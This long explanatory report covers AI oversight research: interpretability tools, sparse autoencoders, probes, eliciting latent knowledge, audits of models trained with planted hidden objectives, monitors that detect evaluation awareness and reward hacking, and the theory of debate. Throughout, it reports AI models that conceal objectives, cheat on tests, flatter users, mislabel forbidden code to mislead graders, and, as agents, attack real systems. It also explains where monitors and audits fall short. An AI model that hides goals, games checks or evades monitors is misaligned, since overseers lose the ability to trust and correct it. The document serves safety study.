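The argument about speed is much weaker against this arrangement. A software check that adds 5% to an agent's running time slows it only slightly, and the check gets faster as computers do. Gwern's argument about intelligence is harder to answer. If agents learn far more than any passive system can, the checker may not recognise a harmful action. But if most of an agent's ability comes from prediction, as Barak thinks, developers can build the checker from an equally capable predictor, and the gap in ability between checker and agent should be small.

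Anthropic's search for further incidents is an example of checking on a large scale. Anthropic first assigned the search to an agent, which missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Claude only had to read and classify the transcripts, but it is the same model that misbehaved as an agent, and a reviewer might share the faults of the model it reviews. The search also came late, and Anthropic did not identify one of the four incidents, which dated from January 2026, until August. To prevent such an incident, a checker would have to judge each action before the agent carried it out.

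## Learning from a model by reading its insides

Google Translate shows its users translations, but its network must also contain a great deal of knowledge about how languages work, which they never see. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah wanted tools that would let people read such knowledge directly. Evan Hubinger described this idea, called microscope AI, in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, after long discussions with Olah. In his 2020 overview of alignment proposals, Hubinger divides it into two steps:

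1. Train a model to predict some body of data, and use interpretability tools to check that it is only predicting and not also searching for ways to achieve a goal.
2. Use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and let people act on that knowledge.

A model that predicts data well has usually picked up patterns in it, including some that people have missed. Olah compares such a model to a telescope, because astronomers who use a telescope learn a little about it but much more about the stars.

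Microscope AI removes two of the risks described so far. The model takes no actions, so it cannot break into a website to finish a task. It is also not rewarded for explanations that people like, so it has no incentive to mislead its users. But this protection is easy to lose, and Olah and his co-authors warned that a network trained to look good under interpretability tools may learn to fool them.

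People can also misread the network, misuse what they learn or build an agent with it. The predictor might itself contain a planner, since predicting a chess champion's next move, for example, involves working out which moves are good. The check in the first step should catch this, but Hubinger doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between modelling and planning.

### Why one neuron is not one concept

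When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. Researchers treat the list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells, produces 1,152 activations per layer for each gene it processes.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as *From conservation scores to language models* describes in models of proteins. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to concepts. A feature is strong when the activation vector extends far in its direction.

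A space with 1,152 dimensions can hold only 1,152 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these to store more features than it has neurons, provided that only a few features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition.

Suppose a tiny model has two neurons and three features. It represents cell division by the direction (1, 0), immune signalling by (−0.6, 0.8) and protein repair by (−0.6, −0.8). At strength 2, immune signalling produces the activations (−1.2, 1.6) and protein repair produces (−1.2, −1.6). The first neuron has the same value in both cases, so nobody could tell from that neuron alone which process was present.

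### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

In practice nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns them from a large collection of the first network's activations. As *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains, a sparse autoencoder turns its input into a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero. Ordinary autoencoders instead compress their input into a shorter list.

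The autoencoder first converts an activation vector x into feature strengths f, and then uses them to build a copy of x, written x̂:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the vectors b and c. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. A standard loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

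L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the error in the copy, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ.

Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions in the tiny model, b and c are zero and λ is 0.1. It receives the activations (−1.2, 1.6). Multiplying them by the three directions gives −1.2 for cell division, 2 for immune signalling and −0.56 for protein repair. ReLU turns this into (0, 2, 0), which reproduces the activations exactly, so the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The strengths (1.2, 3, 1) would also reproduce them exactly, but with a loss of 0.1 × 5.2 = 0.52. The penalty therefore favours the simpler explanation, in which only immune signalling is present.

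The method works less well when features overlap. In the tiny model, cell division and immune signalling overlap by 0.6, on a scale where identical directions score 1. If both are present at strength 1, the activations are (0.4, 0.8), and the same calculation gives each a strength of only 0.4. Large networks have more room to keep features apart. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the average overlap between two Geneformer features was below 0.05.

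Kendiukhov used a variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the 32 strongest features for each input. It found 82,525 features across Geneformer's 18 layers. To work out what each feature meant, he compared the 20 genes that activated it most strongly with five biological databases. One feature responded most to CDK1, CDC20 and other genes involved in cell division. About 52% of the features matched at least one known process or relationship. The rest could be undiscovered biology, patterns that mean little to people, or noise.

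### Testing features and tracing circuits

A match with a database shows that a feature is active when a concept is present, but not that the model uses the feature to make its predictions. To test that, researchers change the feature and see what happens to the output.

Kendiukhov chose 50 features with many database matches in one of Geneformer's middle layers. He set each to zero, let the remaining layers run as usual and measured how much the predictions changed. For the typical feature, predictions about genes related to its supposed meaning changed 2.36 times as much as predictions about other genes. The ratio was above 10 for 12% of the features but 2 or less for 40%, even though he had picked features that seemed easy to interpret. Researchers can also strengthen a feature, and *InterPLM* (2024) describes doing this to steer the protein sequences that a model generates.

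A circuit is a group of connected features that together perform a computation. Olah's team found a simple one in image classifiers, where separate features detect dogs facing left and dogs facing right, and a later feature combines them to detect dogs facing either way. Researchers can trace circuits by silencing one feature and recording which features in later layers change.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov did this for Geneformer and a similar model, scGPT, and found 96,892 connections, about 53% of which made biological sense. He also compared the circuits with experiments in which biologists had suppressed genes in real cells. The circuits predicted the direction of the effect correctly 56.4% of the time, slightly better than chance. They describe how the models compute their predictions but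 don't reliably show how genes control each other.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most direct test of whether people can learn something new from a network comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people did not, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

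They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. This picked out ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered. They then searched for a candidate concept, which was a direction in the network's activations that was stronger along the preferred sequence than along the others and involved as few neurons as possible.

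Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first checked whether each concept could be taught, by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and testing that version on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining concept was new, keeping it only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of those left, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

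The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
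| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. Without that weakness, White would have been losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards.

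The results are encouraging, but the study had only four participants and no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have improved because they had learned to expect strange moves. A control group could have studied randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers did make this comparison with their AI student, which improved much more when it trained on examples of a concept than on random positions.

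Schut and colleagues used a direction in AlphaZero's activations to select good examples of a concept, and the grandmasters learned from the moves, not from a description read out of the network. The researchers tried to describe the concepts in words but thought that their descriptions might not capture them fully. Microscope AI requires a passive predictor, but AlphaZero was trained to win games. The experiment therefore tests whether people can learn from a network's insides, but not whether the whole proposal is safe.

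### Findings from biology models

Biology is closer to what Olah had in mind, because the models predict data about the world. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) is probably the clearest example. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, studied Pleiades, a model that can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and found that nine features accounted for most of the model's ability to identify patients. All nine were strongly correlated with the length of the fragments. This was surprising because earlier Alzheimer's research had concentrated on methylation, a chemical modification of DNA.

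They then built a much simpler classifier that used 11 measurements of fragment length and nothing else from Pleiades. They developed it with data from 81 people and tested it on 25 others from a separate study. Given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, it would rank the patient as more likely to have the disease 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on methylation would do so only 55% of the time.

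With so few people, the true figure for fragment length could be anywhere from 56% to 95%. Goodfire also notes that fragment length may reflect how researchers collected the samples rather than the disease. The idea was not entirely new, because cancer researchers already used fragment length. Still, by studying the model's insides, people found a signal they had not expected to matter, which they could then test without the model.

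Models of proteins have produced more modest results. *InterPLM* reports features in the protein model ESM-2 that match known structures, such as the parts of an enzyme where reactions take place. Some are active on proteins whose database entries lack the corresponding label, which suggests that the entries are incomplete. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with laboratory measurements of damaged proteins. It finds that proteins lost more of their function when a mutation silenced a feature at more positions. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* identifies previously unknown parts of small antibodies that may help them withstand heat, though this still needs to be tested in experiments.

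### Whether there is knowledge to read

Microscope AI works only if the model has learned something true about the world in a form that people can understand. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, object that interpretability explains the model and not the world. They cite an experiment in which models learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately without learning Newton's laws, so no interpretability tool could have found those laws in the models.

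Kendiukhov found the same problem with Geneformer. He examined experiments in which biologists had suppressed 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off. If the model had learned which genes each factor controls, suppressing a factor should have specifically affected the features for its genes. This happened for only three of the 48. Training the autoencoder on cells from several tissues raised the number to five, so the main problem was probably the model, not the autoencoder. Geneformer had learned which genes tend to be active together, but very little about which genes control others.

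Posner and colleagues conclude that developers should train models to represent mechanisms from the start. That may be necessary for finding laws of nature, but people can also use knowledge that falls well short of a law. In the Alzheimer's case, for example, researchers learned only which measurement to look at.

Even if the knowledge is there, people may not be able to understand it. Olah expects features to become clearer as models improve, because weak models rely on confused concepts. Beyond roughly human level, he expects the concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien. AlphaZero offers some support for both predictions. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could find many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game. The concepts that Schut and colleagues taught were hard to put into words, but grandmasters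 could apparently learn some of them from examples. This kind of teaching may be hard to repeat in other fields, because few have experts of that calibre and a program that can supply the right answer to every exercise.

### Whether the tools read it correctly

A sparse autoencoder always produces a list of features, but these may not match the units the network uses. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites research showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Autoencoders also reconstruct a network's activations imperfectly. Kendiukhov's accounted for 77 to 85% of the variation in Geneformer's activations, so his catalogue missed anything the model stored in the remainder. Sparse autoencoders are useful mainly for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know which concept they want, simpler methods trained on labelled examples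 tend to find it more reliably, according to *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

Olah replies that a complete and faithful reading is possible with enough work. He imagines turning a network into code that people can understand, even if that code is as long as the Linux kernel. The incomplete catalogues made so far are a long way from that.

A better reply is that microscope AI can tolerate mistakes. If a feature suggests that fragment length matters, researchers can measure fragment length in new patients. A wrong reading then leads to a failed experiment. Errors matter more when people use the same tools to decide whether a model is safe, because they might miss a dangerous feature. The reply is weaker for knowledge that people can't easily test, such as a prediction about the effects of an economic policy over ten years.

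### Whether people can keep up

Reading a network takes time. Kendiukhov's two catalogues together contain about 107,000 features, and an expert who spent five minutes on each would need more than four years of full-time work. Language models can suggest labels much faster, but *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* notes that careful labelling on this scale costs more than some research groups can afford. Relying on language models also brings back the problem that microscope AI was supposed to avoid, since people would again have to trust a model's answers.

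AI agents can search for discoveries themselves, a task that microscope AI would leave to people. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that about 950 agents searched a huge DNA database and, mostly on their own, found an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The announcement was controversial. Anthropic's experts do not know what the system does, and finding out will take human effort.

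Hubinger replies that involving a person costs little when there are only a few important decisions, such as which research programme to fund. The Alzheimer's study suggests that people may not have to read a whole network, since nine features were enough to produce a useful hypothesis. But microscope AI could not control a robot's hand or make thousands of small decisions, each worth too little to justify paying a person. Olah himself thinks microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents, and he expects interpretability to help mainly by finding faults in a model before anyone deploys it.

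## Using interpretability to check a model

It makes sense to check any model, including an agent, for faults before deployment. Developers examine the model's internal activity for things its answers may not reveal, such as whether it recognises a safety test or pursues a goal nobody intended.

### What the model knows and what people believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record. A planning program uses the model to search for actions that lead to footage people like. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage shows happy people whatever is happening. The model may well represent the tampering internally, because it has to predict what a tampered camera will show, but it outputs only the predicted footage. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting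 the model to report such facts.

An obvious approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to answer one question. Suppose the question is whether a painting is still in a museum, and two of the model's activations matter. The first is 1 if the painting is there and −1 if it is gone. The second is 1 if footage of the museum shows the painting and −1 if it does not. People label the training cases by watching the footage.

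| What happens | Activations | Human label | Probe that reads the first activation | Probe that reads the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The painting stays | (1, 1) | Present | Present | Present |
| A thief takes it in full view | (−1, −1) | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | (−1, 1) | Present | Gone | Present |

If the training set contains only the first two kinds of case, both probes match every label, so the labels give no reason to prefer the one that reports the truth. Adding the third kind makes this worse, because the people are fooled and their labels match the probe that reports what the camera shows.

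Developers could stage some thefts and label them correctly. That would rule out the second probe, but not a probe that reports what a well-informed investigator would conclude. Such a probe would be wrong whenever a theft fooled the investigator too. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same argument about training a chatbot to be honest. If people reward it only on questions they can answer, the training doesn't favor telling the truth over telling them what they think is true. The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

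This problem matters for questions that people cannot answer themselves, which are the ones they would most like to consult the model about. It does not affect a probe that detects a text's language, because people can label the language reliably and so can easily train and test the probe.

### Searching for a planted objective

One way to test whether people can uncover what a model conceals is to deliberately give it a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, whose objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would be worse off.

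*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how this model was made. Its training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, while others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

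Four teams then tried to find the model's objective, and three succeeded. The successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model. The successful teams had several advantages over the fourth, so the result does not show how much interpretability contributed.

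In a 2025 follow-up, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which could repeat the audit many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented paper. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mostly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. Such a search might fail in a real audit, where the harmful data might be extremely rare or no particular document might be responsible.

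### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. The probes also needed little compute. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this result and parallel work.

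*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) also reports disappointing results. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. The paper leaves open whether they are useful for other tasks.

Both comparisons suit probes, because the researchers had labelled examples of what they wanted to detect. No such examples exist for a hidden objective that nobody has discovered, so the results are weaker evidence against using sparse autoencoders to look for one.

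*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Smith, Neel Nanda and their colleagues, describes the DeepMind team's broader move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" of networks. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress by experiment. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team was influenced by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. That work addressed a problem in a current model without needing a complete account of how the model works.

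### Turning activity into text

Other methods use language models to describe activations in words. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. Its developers train it on questions whose answers they already know. They might give the other model an instruction and then ask the oracle what the instruction was. As with the museum probe, they have to hope that the oracle generalises to questions whose answers they cannot find out independently.

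The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs no known answers. It works in four steps:

1. Record the activation vector h at one layer of the target model while it processes some text.
2. Give h to a verbaliser, a modified copy of the target model, which writes an explanation of a few hundred words at most.
3. Give the explanation, without h, to a reconstructor, a second copy cut off at the same layer, which produces a new vector ĥ.
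4. Train the verbaliser to write explanations that bring ĥ closer to h, and train the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing h̄ gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the autoencoder reduces it to 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

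An explanation can score well without being true, or even readable. In some early experiments the text turned into gibberish while the score improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the verbaliser starts out writing ordinary prose. To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, they also paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Any of these changes would have destroyed such a code, but the score fell only slightly.

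This design avoids one cause of the museum problem. No one labels the explanations as true or false, so training does not directly reward the verbaliser for saying what people already believe. The verbaliser might also report something that the target model would lie about if asked. But it could also guess, and describe thoughts that the activations do not contain.

### How accurate the translations are

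Some claims in the explanations are easy to check because they are about the text that the target model was processing. A substantial share of these claims are wrong, and further training did not reduce the errors. The explanations are more accurate about themes than about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recur in the explanations of several neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes and give little weight to single statements.

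Claims about the model's reasoning need a different kind of test. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation of the model's activations at the end of that line suggested that it was already planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activation vectors and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they added the difference at high enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, but even that success would be hard to explain if the text were unrelated to the model's plan.

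The best confirmation of the explanations came from the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker, well before it wrote anything in the other language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the responses in the original language.

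It is harder to confirm that a model privately suspects it is being tested, since there is no record of its beliefs to check against. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers instead checked whether signs of suspicion in the explanations changed as expected under different conditions. The signs were more common in tests than in real use, appearing on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. They increased when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested and decreased when they pushed the other way. More realistic prompts reduced the signs or left them unchanged.

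These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how often the model believes it is being tested. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method found less suspicion than the model openly expressed. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each response, and most of these fell outside the short passage where the model voiced its doubts.

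### The audits of 2026

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their method on the model with the planted objective. This time the auditors were AI agents without access to the training data. According to Anthropic, the agents identified the objective in 12 to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders. Without the autoencoders, they identified it in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

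The translations helped explain the model's odd habits, for example by describing the chocolate in a recipe as a known bias of reward models, but they did not help the auditors find many more of them. When the auditors could search the pre-training data, they did not need the translations, because they found the documents about the invented paper almost at once.

A larger comparison gave less encouraging results for interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

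The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The most helpful added tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue. The interpretability tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but made the results slightly worse on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess.

One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Through ordinary conversation, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight with sparse autoencoders, which pointed it towards the subject of regulation, and in 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools, which don't look inside the model.

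The investigating agent caused some of the failures. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may make better use of what the tools reveal. Other tools were misleading. When the researchers altered a model's activations to make it more honest, it often reported faults it did not have, and the success rate dropped to 22.3%.

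AuditBench came out before natural language autoencoders, so it does not compare them with prompting. The agents in the two studies also had different tasks. In AuditBench, the agent had to identify what the model did, and enough well-chosen prompts can reveal a behaviour that shows up in a model's answers. In the other audit, the agent had to explain why the model behaved as it did. A model's answers alone are much weaker evidence of its motives than of its behaviour, so interpretability probably has most to add there.

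### From full understanding to monitoring

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction much like DeepMind's. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's activity into text are proving more practical, and they underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

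One reason for the change is that a model's written output may become less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI agents have attacked real systems in a series of incidents. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its transcript may not show this.

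The computation that the text methods require limits how widely developers can use them. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so translating a 1,000-token response in full produces about 500,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered full translation impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and agents often produce much longer ones. A monitor that runs continuously has to translate only some activations or use a method that needs less computation.

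Probes are one option that takes fewer resources. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it as it happens. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result, but reward hacking is a good target for a probe because people can label many cases by inspecting the model's work. Another option is the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts a layer represents from how small changes in its activations affect later parts of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards some of the noisiest data and still needs only one matrix multiplication per layer.

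None of these methods has a long track record. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety body, warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

### Finding problems and showing safety

If researchers could turn an entire network into readable code, as Olah hopes, they might be able to show that it contained nothing dangerous. The teams at DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from that goal. When researchers can read only part of a network, an audit that finds no problems is reassuring only to the extent that it was likely to detect any that existed.

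Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. They run an audit that would find such an objective 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden objective falls only to 0.085/0.985, or about 8.6%. With a 90% detection rate, it would fall to about 1.1%.

Repeating a weak audit with the same tool helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because they can all fail for the same reason. With 20 independent attempts, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. Natural language autoencoders revealed the planted objective when applied to a layer just before the middle of the network, but the output of those applied to a later layer referred to particular biases and not to reward models. The auditors would also have to recognise the one correct report among 20. In the experiment, a grader who already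 knew the answer did this for them.

Nobody knows the success rate for a real hidden objective either, because all these figures come from models with planted objectives. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow, deliberate training may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by itself.

There is much better evidence that interpretability can find some problems. It led researchers to the faulty translations in Opus 4.6's training data. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden programming shortcut during training and labelled its code as free of it, and interpretability suggested that the model meant the label to mislead whoever graded the work. People can investigate findings like these by other means, and a false alarm only wastes their time, but when a tool misses a problem they have nothing to follow up.

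The move towards text could leave some dangers undetected. A model may be unable to state a planted trigger, a phrase that sets off some hidden behaviour, even though methods that examine the model's mechanisms directly can detect the trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether their autoencoders would catch a danger stored this way.

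## How debate works in theory

Interpretability tools look for faults inside a model. In debate, a second model looks for faults in what the first one says, and nobody has to read the activity of either. Irving and colleagues describe a game with five steps:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements.
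4. A judge reads the debate and decides which model won.
5. One model's win is the other's loss, and each model tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge might follow an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Nobody assigns either model the wrong side, so neither has to lie. After training, developers can stop at step 2 and use the answer.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy, and models that practise debating against copies of themselves should learn it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and judge.

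### Why one line of argument can be enough

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice, the first model, answers Alaska, and Bob, the second, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she resigns and Bob wins.

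The judge could have felt sure after the second statement and again after the third, while still missing something each time. The debate therefore continues until a debater gives up, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner.

A complete comparison would also cover beaches, prices and the weather in each month. With ten possible replies at each of four turns, there would be 10,000 lines of argument, and this debate follows one. One line is enough if both debaters are skilful, because Alice will choose her strongest objection to Bali, and if Bob can answer it, he could have answered the weaker ones too. Changing the subject counts as losing, so if Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali was better than Alaska.

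### What a weak judge can decide

To find out how hard a question debate could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, H. Here "fast" means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Computer scientists group problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. The class that H can handle depends on how much help H gets.

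| Who helps the judge | What the judge can decide | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Whether H(q) = 1 | P | Is this multiplication correct? |
| One model, which supplies x | Whether some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP | Does this large Sudoku have a solution? |
| Alice supplies x, and Bob replies with y | Whether some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P | Is there a proposal to which nobody has a good objection? |
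| Alice and Bob, over many turns | The same, with many alternating choices | PSPACE | Can the first player force a win in Go with a limited number of turns? |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

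The proof is short because it uses a standard result. Any yes-or-no question in PSPACE has an equivalent of the form "is there an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, for which H accepts?" This can be read as a game in which Alice chooses x₀ and x₂ and Bob chooses x₁. If the answer is yes, Alice can get H to accept whatever Bob chooses; otherwise, Bob can get H to reject whatever Alice chooses.

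The standard result relies on repeatedly halving the disputed computation. If a program runs for a million steps, one debater, Alice, can state what its memory contained after 500,000, and the other, Bob, can say which half of the run she has misreported. After about 20 rounds, their disagreement is down to a single step, which the judge can check.

Counting primes works the same way. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice says 169. She has to say how many there are in each half of the range, and her numbers have to add up to 169. She might correctly say 95 below 500 and then claim 74 from 500 to 999, where there are 73. Bob picks the upper half. Alice now claims 37 primes from 500 to 749, which is right, and 37 from 750 to 999, where there are 36, so Bob picks the upper part again. After about ten halvings, one number remains. It might be 961, which Alice has counted as prime,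 and the judge finds that it is 31 × 31. The judge has done a few additions and tested one number instead of a thousand. If Alice had said 168, Bob would have had no false claim to pursue.

Going from 1,000 to 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, would only increase the number of halvings from ten to 100. But Bob must know the true count in every range to play this way. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, not a prediction about real models.

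The theory also assumes the judge never makes mistakes. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and they may have to judge debates they barely understand. Suppose Alice says the first error in an enormous proof is on page 1,729. The debate could narrow to one small inference whose logic the judge can check without knowing what the technical words mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this example unsettling and left open whether people could judge such debates reliably.

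### The 2018 image test

Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that they had trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. Two debaters, who could see the whole image, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and the judge then decided which of the two was more likely. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% with six chosen by the debaters, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

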